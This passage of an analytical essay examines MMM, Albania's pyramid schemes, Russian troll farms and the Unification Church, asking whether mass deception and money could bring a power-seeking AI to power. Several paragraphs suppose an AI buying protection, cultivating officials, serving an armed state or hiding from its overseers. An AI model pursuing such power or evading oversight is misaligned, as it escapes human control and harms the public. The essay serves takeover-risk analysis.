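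An AI with money could buy protection in the same way, and might make better use of it. Ten years without interference would give a patient AI a long time to place allies in a government or make the government depend on it. The scam industry is a partial test of whether that kind of dependence protects an organization. *Policies and Patterns* (Sims 2025) estimated that the industry's revenue equalled nearly half the combined economic output of its main host countries. If the estimate is even roughly right, Cambodia's rulers had a very strong financial reason to keep the industry going. They still handed over its best-known businessman within three months of the American indictment and then closed most of the large compounds.

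Cambodia's rulers may have given up less than it seems, if the critics are right that the organisations and their political partners survived. But the rulers still decided whom to give up. Even controlling Cambodia would not have put Chen beyond the reach of other states. During the recent border conflict, Thailand bombed Cambodian casino and hotel complexes that it described as scam centres, according to *From Fraud to the Frontlines*, a report by the American think tank CSIS. Thai officials alleged that the Cambodian army was using the sites, but this remains in dispute.

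## MMM, a pyramid scheme whose founder won a seat in parliament

Sergei Mavrodi, a Russian mathematician who ran a pyramid scheme called MMM, got his protection from voters instead of buying it from officials, as Chen allegedly did. In October 1994, a few weeks after leaving jail, he won a seat in the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament. Unlike Prince Group's alleged victims, most of MMM's investors lived and could vote in the country where the scheme was based. The case tests whether a swindler can get political support from the people whose money he has taken.

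### How the scheme worked

MMM sold shares to the public and promised to buy them back at prices it announced in advance and kept raising. The price of a share rose from 1,600 roubles (about $1) in February 1994 to 105,600 roubles (more than $50) by 25 July, according to The Moscow Times' *Thousands Protest as MMM Halts Sales*. Russian officials had long warned that MMM had no substantial investments. It used buyers' money to pay investors who sold their shares back, so it could keep its promise only while more money came in than went out. On 26 July it stopped paying, and some 20,000 investors gathered outside its Moscow headquarters.

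Estimates at the time put the number of people who lost money at 5 million to 10 million. The upper figure matches Mavrodi's own count of his shareholders, so it may be too high. The Moscow Times' *Mavrodi Convicted of Fraud in MMM Trial* later gave a range of 2 million to 10 million. Russia had about 148 million people, so even 5 million would be about one in thirty. Storm's spammers persuaded a far smaller share of the people they contacted, but MMM could advertise on national television, Russia had no law against pyramid schemes, and for nearly six months investors who sold in time made a profit. Some investors also knew the risk, including a 60-year-old who told The Moscow Times she had always known she might lose her money, as she did.

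### Turning shareholders into voters

Mavrodi used his shareholders to pressure the government well before MMM collapsed. When the tax police demanded its accounts in April 1994, he threatened to suspend business and leave the government to face 5 million shareholders, according to The Moscow Times' *Is the MMM Pyramid About to Crumble?*. In July he took out newspaper advertisements in which he called the shareholders a "political force" and threatened to hold a referendum among them on confidence in the government. Lyonya Golubkov, the fictional everyman of MMM's television commercials, ranked above President Yeltsin in opinion polls, according to Borenstein's *Pyramids and Prophets*.

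Police arrested Mavrodi in August and charged him with tax evasion. Many investors blamed the state for their losses, and some picketed or went on hunger strike in his support. In September he registered as a candidate in a by-election in Mytishchi, a district just north of Moscow, and in October a court released him pending trial. He was open about running to avoid arrest, since police could not arrest a deputy without the Duma's approval. *Out of Russia* (Higgins, 1994) reports him saying that he would probably be back under arrest if he lost. With prison the likely alternative, running was worthwhile even if he had little chance of winning.

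Mavrodi promised the district $10 million of his own money, including a telephone for every family. A local official told The Moscow Times in *Mavrodi* that only about $1,330 ever arrived, for a hospital. Shareholders cared most about his promise that MMM would start paying again if he won. They had a reason to vote for him even if they didn't like or trust him, because his defeat would probably end their hopes of getting anything back. The Independent's *Crook dupes Russians from his cell* describes an unemployed former soldier who had borrowed 5 million roubles to invest in MMM and said he would do anything to keep it going, including buying more shares.

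Mavrodi won nearly 27% of the vote in a field of twelve, and his closest rivals took about 14% each. Turnout was 30%, according to The Moscow Times' *MMM's Mavrodi Voted Into Duma*. The district had about 500,000 voters, so roughly 40,000 people, or 8% of the electorate, voted for him. An estimated 36,000 MMM shareholders lived there.

The two numbers are close enough to suggest that he won few votes from anyone else, though we can't check who voted for him. It also helped that Vladimir Zhirinovsky's ultranationalist party campaigned for him, that he spent heavily on advertising, and that many voters had given up on politicians. The Los Angeles Times' *In Suburban Moscow By-Election, Ballot Offers Cautionary Preview of 1996 Presidential Race* (1994) quotes a national poll in which 53% of Russians trusted no politicians.

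So a scheme's investors can become a voting bloc, at least where 8% of the electorate is enough to win. The district probably didn't have an unusual proportion of shareholders. They made up about 7% of its voters, and 5 million to 10 million shareholders nationwide would have been a similar share of Russia's electorate. That many people could have supported a fair-sized party, but the party would still have needed allies to govern.

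### Two days of gratitude

On the Tuesday after the Sunday vote, thousands of investors waited in the rain outside MMM's headquarters for the payments to begin. Loudspeakers played a recorded statement from Mavrodi suspending all shares issued before November until the new year. But MMM was selling new shares, which it promised to buy back a week later for 27% more. The crowd threw bottles and shouted "Thief!" The Moscow Times' *Furious Investors Turn on Mavrodi* reports that this was the first time since the collapse that investors had directed their anger at him. Some people still queued to buy the new shares.

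Mavrodi's supporters had stuck with him for three months after losing their savings, probably because he could blame the government. While he was in jail, he had an excuse for not paying them. He lost that excuse when he won the election, and many of them turned on him within two days. A cleverer politician might have kept their hopes up longer, perhaps by paying a few investors at a time.

Two days later, he said he had little interest in politics and had run only to get out of prison, according to The Moscow Times' *Mavrodi Announces MMM Purges*. But he tried to form a group of deputies to defend investors in schemes like his. An ally said 16 deputies had agreed to join, but a group needed 35 to register, The Moscow Times reported in *Mavrodi to Join Forces With Zhirinovsky Aide*.

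In December only 88 deputies voted to confirm his election, well short of the 226 he needed, according to The Moscow Times' *Duma Refuses to Approve Mavrodi*. The newspaper's *Mavrodi Accepted Into Duma* reports that the Duma's lawyers then advised that it had no legal power to turn him away, and that the speaker gave him his parliamentary card more than eleven weeks after the vote.

By September 1995 Mavrodi had visited the Duma once and had founded a party for his shareholders, which he called the largest in Russia. The Moscow Times' *Mavrodi Wages 'War' As State Blocks Party* reports that the election commission refused to register it because he had promised that shareholders who joined would be compensated first. About 200 people came to a protest he called against the decision.

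Prosecutors had been trying to get the founder's immunity lifted since at least July, but the Duma was unwilling at first, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Prosecutors Focus on Two Duma Deputies* (1995). In October the Duma expelled him, after his seat had protected him for less than a year. Bratersky (2012) wrote that he was still the only deputy a majority of the Duma had voted to eject. He tried to run for president in 1996, but officials ruled that most of the signatures he had submitted were forged. He later went into hiding. Police caught him in 2003, and a court convicted him of fraud in 2007.

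### Could a more ambitious man have gone further?

Mavrodi could almost certainly have gained more political power, because he hardly tried. He skipped the candidates' debates, and as soon as he had won, he broke his main promise, which was to give the district $10 million, or about $250 for each vote he received. He could probably have afforded it, since investigators later estimated that he had made off with up to $100 million.

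Mavrodi could probably also have kept his seat. The Los Angeles Times' *Criminals Lie Low in Parliament*, written five years after his election, reports that deputies were reluctant to lift a colleague's immunity because they might need their own. They had lifted it only twice, and one deputy said this was because the chamber hated both men. A swindler who attended sessions and did favours for other deputies might have been safe for years.

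The same report describes a parliament that attracted many suspected criminals. Police found that 105 candidates in the 1999 election had criminal convictions. Criminals sought seats in the Duma because they were fairly easy to get and offered excellent protection, which fits the argument that profit-seekers would take power if it were easy to get. But the objection also holds here, because a criminal who wanted only protection had little reason to aim higher. Mavrodi's record therefore shows that a swindler can reach the middle of the scale, but it is weak evidence that an ambitious one could not have gone further.

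A better reason to doubt that he could have is that much of his support came from people to whom he owed money, so the more supporters he had, the more he owed. Paying 10 million investors $100 each would have cost $1 billion, which is about as much as MMM ever collected, by the very rough estimates in the Los Angeles Times (1994). It is also ten times investigators' highest estimate of what he had kept. He could perhaps have paid the investors in one district, but not those in the whole country.

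This limit applies to anyone who builds a following on promises of money, whatever their goal. An AI that earned a large income could pay more of its supporters, and one that offered friendship or a cause might not need to pay them at all. It would then have to win over people with no stake in its success, which is harder and which Mavrodi seems never to have managed.

Mavrodi later claimed larger ambitions. In 2011 he launched a new MMM, which he openly called a pyramid, and the following year he founded a party with the stated aim of causing a "world financial apocalypse". Delegates from almost 50 Russian regions attended its founding congress, according to The Moscow Times' *MMM Founder Mavrodi Creates Political Party* (2012). His followers also tried to stand for a council that Russia's opposition movement was electing, but the organisers rejected them and offered to refund their fees,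 as Global Voices' *Russia* (2012) describes. He never won another seat, though by then most Russians knew him as a convicted fraudster, and he may have talked of an apocalypse only to advertise the new scheme.

### Albania

Mavrodi's problem may have been that too few Russians had invested. Albania is a test of that explanation, because perhaps two-thirds of its population had put money into pyramid schemes by the end of 1996. The schemes owed them the equivalent of almost half of the country's annual output. When the schemes collapsed early the next year, protests turned into an armed revolt. Crowds looted army depots, the government lost control of the south, and about 2,000 people died. The prime minister resigned in March, and the president resigned in July, after his party lost an election to the Socialists, an established opposition party. The man who ran the largest scheme went to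 prison. The victims' anger brought down the government, but the schemes' owners could not use that anger because much of it was directed at them.

### Denis Pushilin and the Donetsk People's Republic

One MMM organiser, Denis Pushilin, did eventually lead something like a state. Pushilin, who is from the Donetsk region of eastern Ukraine, worked for the new MMM from 2011 to 2013 and became one of its leading figures in the country. He joined its Ukrainian political party and stood for parliament in a district near Kyiv in December 2013, but won only 0.08% of the vote.

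In April 2014 he led a rally in Donetsk and demanded a referendum on independence from Ukraine. On 19 May, about five months after his defeat near Kyiv, he became chairman of the Supreme Council of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic, a post that made him head of state under its draft constitution.

Pushilin is unlikely to have become several hundred times more persuasive in the meantime. The election was a poor test of his abilities, since he was unknown around Kyiv and might have done better at home. Some people in Donetsk opposed the new government in Kyiv, which had come to power after mass protests drove out President Yanukovych in February, and years of promoting MMM may have taught Pushilin how to address a crowd. Persuasion may therefore explain why he, rather than another local activist, stood at the front of the rally.

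It doesn't explain how the republic survived. Russia had annexed Crimea in March, and in April armed men led by a former Russian intelligence officer seized the town of Sloviansk, in the Donetsk region. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Russia had effective control of the separatist areas from 11 May, eight days before Pushilin took office. When the Ukrainian army nearly retook them that August, Russian troops helped drive it back. Those troops could have kept even a leader with no popular support in office.

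Pushilin's later career also depended little on voters. He resigned in July 2014 but returned to lead the republic's parliament the following year. He became acting head of the republic in September 2018, after a bomb killed his predecessor. He officially won 61% of the vote in an election two months later, but Ukraine and Western governments did not recognise it, and a vote held under armed occupation is weak evidence of his popularity. Russia annexed the region in 2022 and kept him as its head.

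Mavrodi relied on followers who could abandon him as soon as he let them down, and many did. Pushilin had a coercive backer, Russia, which had enough armed force to keep him in office whether or not people in Donetsk supported him. But Russia can also remove him, so he has never had decisive power.

Anyone who counts Pushilin as a separatist leader rather than an MMM organiser will leave him out of the record of scammers. Including him does little to show that mass deception leads to power, though, because the support he needed most came from a government. An AI that could not win votes might gain office the same way, by making itself useful to a state that already had an army. It would need to win over only the few people who commanded that army, so the response rates of spam and pyramid schemes would be very weak evidence about its chances.

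## Russia's paid propagandists and what their work achieved

The Russian government, whose troops kept Pushilin in office, also pays companies to influence public opinion in countries where it has no troops. The people who work for these companies have little to fear from Russian prosecutors, and their client wants political results, not money. If scammers were mainly limited by greed and fear of prison, these propagandists should have achieved noticeably more than scammers have.

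Researchers know an unusual amount about two of the companies. The Internet Research Agency tried to influence the 2016 US election, and researchers could look for an effect on voters because a survey happened to be running at the time. The Social Design Agency has targeted Europe and America since 2022, and thousands of its internal files have leaked.

### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as ordinary social media users. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with catering contracts from the Kremlin, funded it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) concluded that the Russian government had tasked and supported the agency's American campaign. President Putin denied knowing about the campaign.

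In 2015 about 400 people worked there in 12-hour shifts. Managers watched them by CCTV and were "obsessed with statistics" such as page views and clicks. One employee had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and at least 150 comments on her colleagues' posts each shift. By July 2016 more than 80 people were working on the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* (2018). The wider project, which also aimed propaganda at Russians and at other countries, had a budget of over $1.25 million a month.

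The agency spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements over two years. Most of its output cost nothing to publish, including 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen some of this material.

The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency wanted to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton, but that most of its posts dealt with divisive subjects such as race, immigration and guns. A former employee said the task was to set Americans against their own government. The agency also carried on after its candidate won, which we would not expect of people with narrow political goals if the objection were right. Its Instagram activity more than tripled after the election, and it organised rallies in New York for and against Trump on the same day.

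Some Americans signed petitions, taught self-defence classes and helped stage rallies at the agency's request, without knowing that they were dealing with Russians. These are much bigger favours than opening an electronic postcard, and a rally needs only a few willing organisers.

US prosecutors indicted 13 Russians and three companies in February 2018. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the accused were at little risk as long as they stayed there. In September 2017, one of them had written of "a slight crisis here at work" because the FBI had discovered what they were doing.

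### What happened to the voters

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, looked for changes in the views and votes of people whose Twitter feeds contained the agency's posts. The polling firm YouGov had surveyed 1,496 Americans in three waves between April 2016 and the eve of the election, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. All had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed over eight months, and identified those from accounts Twitter had linked to the agency.

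They estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds. But 1% of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent received about four posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent received none from the agency. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many of the agency's posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who were going to vote for Trump anyway.

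In April and again just before the election, respondents stated their positions on eight issues, such as a border wall and tariffs on China, and said where they thought each candidate stood. Eady and colleagues compared each person's two sets of answers. People with more Russian posts in their feeds had not moved towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of 18 measures, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention.

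They found no sign of an effect on voting either. Their best estimate was that the posts reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a reduction of 1.15 points to an increase of 0.78. If the true figure was at the top of that range and 0.78% of Twitter users switched from Clinton to Trump, the national margin would have moved by about a third of a point, because only about one adult in five used Twitter. That is less than Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, and Clinton would have needed to win other states as well.

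The study covers only Twitter, and the researchers could see which posts appeared in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. Exposure to the posts was not random, so people who received many of them may have differed from the rest in ways that hid an effect. And because strong Republicans had the heaviest exposure, we can infer little from the results about how undecided voters would have reacted to the same number of posts.

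Eady and colleagues also say the campaign may have done its greatest damage by convincing Americans that it had worked. Many people came to doubt that the election was legitimate. A comparison of individual Twitter feeds cannot detect an effect that reached everyone through the news.

A survey of this size would also miss rare but strong effects. If the posts had turned one user in a thousand into a committed activist, the sample would have contained only one or two of them. An effect this rare would hardly matter in a national election, but it might matter to a power-seeker looking for a few helpers.

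### How the Social Design Agency measured success

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm with just over 100 staff, works for Russia's presidential administration. In 2022 it and another contractor began copying the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and the *Washington Post*. Each copy contained one planted story, and its other links led to the real newspaper. Staff then posted comments on social media to attract readers. The campaign became known as Doppelganger.

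In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's files to German and Estonian journalists. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes quotas much like those in St Petersburg. A project for Germany and France required 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. The agency claimed its bots produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day.

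Some targets did concern public opinion. One document set a goal of 20% in the polls for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that opposes aid to Ukraine. But the agency would meet this target even if the AfD reached 20% because of immigration or energy prices. When far-right parties gained seats in the European Parliament in June 2024, the agency reported "a serious success". It conceded in the same document that these gains might not help Russia, since Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, supports Ukraine.

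Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the files and discussed them in Jurecic, Rid and Patja's *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (2024). He was struck by how proud the agency was of getting caught. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about its work, and a promotional video for the presidential administration mentioned the name Doppelganger in its first sentence. In some internal reports, the agency boasted of Western coverage before giving any figures for what its staff had done. Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin. He found its record-keeping so careless that he would not accept its claims as evidence that it had even done the work.

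In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) also studied the files and found that the agency had exploited Western countermeasures to strengthen its own position. They judged that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact.

The embarrassment of the leak did not change these habits much. For *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) obtained a second set of files, including a report on a September 2025 operation in which a group of men left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. The report ends with a long list of news articles about the operation. According to another file, a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai got 86 million views. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*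 confirms that the story drew millions of views before journalists debunked it, but view counts don't measure how many viewers believed it.

The agency's plan for this year, *Projects 2026*, sets monthly targets for eight projects. For example, a fake think tank is to publish 230 texts and 500 images, and another project is to post 540 videos for French audiences. None of the targets is for poll results or votes.

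### Why a contractor is a poor test

A client who can't tell whether propaganda changes minds has to pay for something he can see, so the contractor supplies plenty of that. This is another example of Goodhart's law, like the schools in Armstrong's example.

A propagandist who needed results would work differently. He would test different messages on randomly chosen groups and drop whatever failed. He would look for undecided voters and spend little time on people who already agreed with him. He would also want to stay hidden. Press coverage describing the Social Design Agency as a dangerous threat may help it renew its contract, but an AI hiding from its overseers would want to avoid such attention.

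The Kremlin may be getting what it wants. According to one leaked message, influence campaigns are meant to help Russia "maintain the image of a superpower", and press coverage can do that even if no voters change their minds. In that case the agency is doing its job reasonably well, but we can learn even less from its record about someone who wants control.

The client also has good reason to keep its contractors weak. In the chats that Laine and colleagues describe, an official in the presidential administration demanded to know why staff had taken notes at closed meetings, and another participant told her how often the agency's director had been seen in the office. A director watched this closely would struggle to build a following of his own.

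Prigozhin was much less closely controlled, and he did eventually turn against Russia's military leadership. In June 2023 he sent the Wagner Group, his private army, towards Moscow. He called off the march within about a day and died in a plane crash two months later. Even after a decade in the propaganda business, he relied on soldiers when he wanted to coerce the government.

### What audiences resist

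Bad incentives can't be the whole explanation, because people who very much want results also struggle to change votes. A presidential candidate has far more to gain from persuading voters than a clerk in St Petersburg does, and usually has more money and a better understanding of the country. Yet Eady and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments in which campaign contact had minimal effects in American general elections. They also cite research finding that Hitler's speeches between 1927 and 1933 did little to increase the Nazi vote. Hitler still took over a state, which suggests that his speeches contributed less to his success than people tend to assume.

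In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers an explanation that would apply to any sender. He argues that people compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker knows the subject and has their interests at heart. They usually reject messages that fail these checks. Mass persuasion therefore works best when it tells people what they already think, and it rarely gets them to act against their own interests.

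The Russian contractors behaved in a way that fits this account. The Internet Research Agency barred its American desk from promoting Russia or Putin, and the Social Design Agency mostly amplified complaints that Americans were already making. Jurecic and colleagues think the most effective Russian operation of 2016 was probably the theft and release of emails from Clinton's campaign and her party. The leak gave newspapers genuine documents, which readers had much more reason to believe than a stranger's tweet.

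The victims of romance-baiting, who seem to be a counterexample, sent large sums to strangers after the fraudsters had given them reasons for trust, as MMM did by paying its early investors. The checks Mercier describes can fail when someone fakes the evidence that people look for, and an AI could do this to many more people than a human fraudster can. The AI would still have to find people who wanted what it was offering.

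A rough comparison with election campaigns suggests that the Russian trolls failed to change votes probably mostly because audiences are hard to persuade. If the trolls' incentives were the main problem, campaigns by people desperate to win should persuade far more voters than the trolls did. One estimate cited by Eady and colleagues is that targeted political advertising changes vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Incentives explain much of the waste, such as the quotas and the pursuit of publicity, and they may explain why so little effort went into reaching undecided voters.

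This division may not hold outside general elections, where voters already know the parties and hear from both sides. People might be easier to persuade on an unfamiliar question that nobody else is campaigning about. Propaganda may also work slowly. An analyst at Hybrid CoE, a research centre in Helsinki that advises European governments, told Laine and colleagues that the effects of the Social Design Agency's work could take years to become visible.

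Audiences' resistance to persuasion also explains less about recruitment than about voting. The Internet Research Agency found Americans to hold rallies by approaching people who already cared about the cause. The leaked instructions for a plan to desecrate a monument to Charles de Gaulle in Paris required the perpetrators to believe they were working for Ukraine. The operation apparently never took place, but a plan like this needs only a few people who already support a cause and are wrong about who is giving the orders.

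### Propaganda with the help of AI

Language models make convincing text cheaper to produce and to adapt to each reader. In 2023 many people expected this to cause a surge in effective misinformation, but Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that these fears were overblown. One of their reasons was that the internet already contains far more falsehoods than most people ever read, so adding more changes little unless more people want to read them.

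The 2024 elections were the first big test. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the evidence and found that the large effects many had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Simon and Altay were partly assessing their own prediction, since they had made the earlier forecast with Mercier. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, an essay by Altay's co-author, adds that a persuasive message still has to compete for people's attention. In one large trial of AI persuasion, the researchers paid participants to talk to the models, and it is unclear how many people would do so without pay.

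This is fairly good evidence about 2024, but AI models have improved enormously since then, and the propagandists made little use of the ones they had. When the Justice Department seized 32 Doppelganger web domains in September 2024, it highlighted the campaign's AI-generated content. But Rid found only one mention of AI in the first set of leaked files, a June 2023 memo that told staff to make memes in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. He assumes staff also used AI for some of their writing, which would be hard to prove, but the delays and mistakes in the comment logs suggested that people were posting by hand.

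The agency's plans for 2026 are more ambitious. It is building imitations of Wikipedia about Germany and Armenia, and the German database already holds more than 200,000 pages. Bloomberg News (2026) reports that sites like these are meant to influence AI chatbots' answers. The targets in *Projects 2026* include "training" six AI platforms on the agency's articles 500 times a month, but the file contains no evidence that any chatbot's answers have changed.

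If the plan worked, it would avoid some of the resistance that Mercier describes. Someone who asks a chatbot a question wants an answer, and may never learn that a Russian contractor wrote the source. The contractor has to plant its articles and hope that a chatbot uses them. An AI that millions of people already consult would have their attention and some of their trust, though they would still notice if it began contradicting what they knew.

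## The Unification Church and its decades of seeking political influence

The Unification Church has sought political influence on its own behalf for more than half a century, using its own money and followers, whereas Russia's contractors worked to monthly quotas for a client who could stop paying them. Sun Myung Moon founded the church in South Korea in 1954, and his widow, Han Hak-ja, has led it since he died in 2012. It is now officially called the Family Federation for World Peace and Unification.

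Moon wanted political influence as well as money. In 1978, a US congressional subcommittee chaired by Donald Fraser concluded that his goals included a world government run by him and his followers, a conclusion the church rejected. In 1982, Moon founded the *Washington Times*, a conservative newspaper that his organisation subsidised for decades. The church therefore had long-term plans, central leadership and an interest in politics, all of which the objection says scammers lack.

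The church also differs from a scam because its followers hold a religious faith, and believing a doctrine that outsiders reject is not fraud. It belongs in the comparison because for decades it persuaded many ordinary people to give money and time, sometimes by methods that Japanese courts have found unlawful, and used what they gave to seek political influence.

### Donations in Japan

Followers in Japan gave money and raised more by selling personal seals, Buddhist altar goods and works of art. By the end of 1986 the press was attacking this trade as "spiritual sales", and the next year lawyers formed a national network to help people who said they had been harmed. In 1994 a court in Fukuoka ordered the church to pay damages for its followers' conduct, according to the Tokyo High Court's decision in the dissolution case (2026).

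In that decision the judges summarise what Japan's education ministry, which supervises the church, alleged about its methods. The ministry said followers approached strangers without mentioning the church, taught them about original sin before they could decide whether to study the faith, and then told them they had to give up property to be free of sin. It said followers warned others that their ancestors' misdeeds would bring disaster on the family unless they donated or bought something.

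The church denied this. It said that it had never sold goods and that the followers in question belonged to separate associations. It also pointed to a 2009 instruction to local leaders not to link donations to ancestral karma and to keep them in proportion to a follower's means. It argued that courts had found against it in only two cases over donations made after that instruction, and that the last of those donations was made in 2014.

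In March 2025 the Tokyo District Court ordered the Unification Church's dissolution, finding that it had unlawfully solicited about 20.4 billion yen from 1,559 people over roughly 40 years. The High Court upheld the order in March 2026 but put the total at about 7.4 billion yen from at least 506 people, as Adnkronos' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order* (2026) reports. On either count the average was 13 to 15 million yen a person, or about $90,000 at recent exchange rates.

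On 22 June 2026, all four Supreme Court justices hearing the case rejected the church's last appeal, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* (2026). They found that the church had solicited large donations in an organised way for many years, Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) reported. This finding matters for the comparison because the church had blamed independent groups of followers.

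Dissolution ends the church's status as a religious corporation and its tax benefits, but followers can still meet and worship as an unincorporated association. The court-appointed liquidator, Hisashi Ito, is selling the church's property to compensate people who gave money. In his seventh report, dated 24 November, Ito (2026) wrote that he had received claims from 411 people. The deadline for claims is May 2027. He had also arranged to dismiss all but a few of the last 30 or so employees on 10 December. Kim (2026) reported in the Korean magazine *Sisa Journal* that followers in Japan were still receiving guidance on making donations after the dissolution order.

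Some outside observers think the courts went too far. Introvigne (2026), in *Japan's Supreme Court Confirms the Dissolution of the Unification Church*, calls the ruling thinly reasoned and worries about religious freedom. Duval (2026) argues that Japan has punished a church for funding humanitarian work abroad.

### Friends in the ruling party

The dissolution case began with the murder of Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister from the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), who was shot in July 2022. The suspect reportedly said that his mother had bankrupted herself by donating to the church, and that he believed Abe was close to it. Abe had spoken at some of its events, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

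That September the LDP published a survey of its members of parliament. Of 379 lawmakers, 179 reported some contact with the church or its affiliates, and the party named 121 of them. Most of the contact was slight, such as giving a speech at an affiliate's meeting or sending a message. Only 17 reported that followers had volunteered in their election campaigns, and two reported organised election support. The lawmakers were describing their own conduct during a scandal, so these numbers may well be too low.

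Even so, it is remarkable that nearly half of a governing party's lawmakers had dealt with a small and controversial church. Few spammers could get a meeting with even one lawmaker. But if the church had controlled the LDP, it could have stopped Fumio Kishida, the prime minister and LDP leader, from acting against it. Kishida told the party to cut its ties with the church. In October 2022 he announced that the government would use its legal powers to question the church, and a year later his education ministry asked the courts to dissolve it.

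### The payments in South Korea

Church officials in South Korea approached politicians with money. On 31 August 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Han, who was 83, to two years in prison over three sets of payments made in 2022.

| When | Recipient | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| January | Kweon Seong-dong, a lawmaker close to Yoon Suk Yeol, then a presidential candidate | 100 million won in cash |
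| March and April | Lawmakers and local branches of Yoon's People Power Party | 144 million won in split donations |
| July | Kim Keon Hee, Yoon's wife | A diamond necklace and a Chanel bag |

South Korea bans political donations by organisations. Split donations get around the ban by dividing the money into smaller sums given under individuals' names. The gifts to Kim were part of a package worth about 80 million won, which reached her through a shaman, Jeon Seong-bae. The three sets of payments totalled less than $250,000, under a tenth of the price of the yacht that the head of Prince Group allegedly bought for a foreign official.

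*Unification Church Saw the Presidential Election as a Chance to Expand* (Choi, 2026), from the Korean news site iNews24, gives the fullest account of the judges' reasoning. They found that the church had backed a friendly candidate to promote its interests through government policy once he won. Yun Young-ho, a senior church official, had planned the payments, and Han had approved them after hearing an outline. The judges treated her motive as a mitigating factor because she had acted more to expand the church and its political influence than to enrich herself, but they held against her that she had tried to shift the blame to Yun.

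The special counsel, an independent prosecutor the government appoints for a particular case, had asked for 13 years. The sentence was much shorter partly because the court acquitted Han of embezzling the money for the split donations and dismissed several other charges. One of the dismissed charges concerned 787 million won that she allegedly sent to politicians in Nepal and Senegal, according to The Korea Times' *Unification Church leader sentenced to 2-year prison term in bribery case* (2026). The court held that the dismissed charges fell outside the special counsel's mandate and did not rule on whether they were true.

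Han denies wrongdoing. The church apologised for causing concern but said it could not accept that she had knowingly ordered or approved anything illegal. Both she and the special counsel, who thinks the sentence is too light, have appealed. The Seoul High Court plans to rule on 24 December 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *Han Hak-ja's Appeal Ruling Due on the 24th of Next Month*. The court had released her on bail because of her health, but sent her back to jail after learning that she had been visiting her residence outside Seoul.

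In a separate investigation, police and prosecutors alleged that the church gave 189 million won in illegal donations to at least 132 politicians between 2019 and 2025. That would be only about $1,000 each. Park (2026) reports in *Unification Church leader attends first appeal hearing* that the investigators did not find enough evidence that Han was directly involved.

### Did followers join the party in large numbers?

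A church that supplied enough of a party's members might be able to choose the party's leader. That would be much closer to command than buying a lawmaker's help, which leaves the lawmaker in charge. In 2025 the special counsel accused Han and others of getting followers to join the People Power Party to influence its 2023 leadership election. None of Han's convictions in August concerned this accusation.

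The best-known evidence that the church infiltrated the party is weak. In September 2025 Korean media reported that investigators had compared a church list of about 1.2 million names with the party's membership roll and found 110,000 to 120,000 people on both. But the party had close to 5 million members in a country of almost 52 million, or about one South Korean in ten. A random list of 1.2 million South Koreans should therefore contain something like 115,000 party members, as the party itself pointed out.

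The calculation doesn't rule out organised recruitment by the church, because its followers might have been less likely than average to join without encouragement, and a few thousand recruits would not be noticeable in totals this large. Recruits could also have had more influence than their share of the membership suggests, because only about 840,000 people were eligible to vote in the 2023 leadership election. A bloc of 10,000 would have been a little over 1% of that electorate, which could decide a very close race but would not give the church control of the party.

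### What the church obtained

The church clearly obtained access in both countries, but whether it also obtained favours is less certain. Prosecutors said its requests in South Korea included development aid for a project in Cambodia and help in buying the news channel YTN. The judges said the payments damaged public trust whether or not the government had granted any of the requests, so the convictions do not show that it granted them.

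The church's political ties may have delayed action against it in Japan. The government took 29 years from the Fukuoka judgment to ask for the church's dissolution, and friendly politicians are an obvious explanation. Another is that Japan had never before dissolved a religious corporation over wrongs under the civil code, and the church's lawyers argued that the law did not allow it, so officials with no ties to the church might also have hesitated. If political ties caused even part of the delay, they were valuable to the church, because it could keep collecting donations in the meantime.

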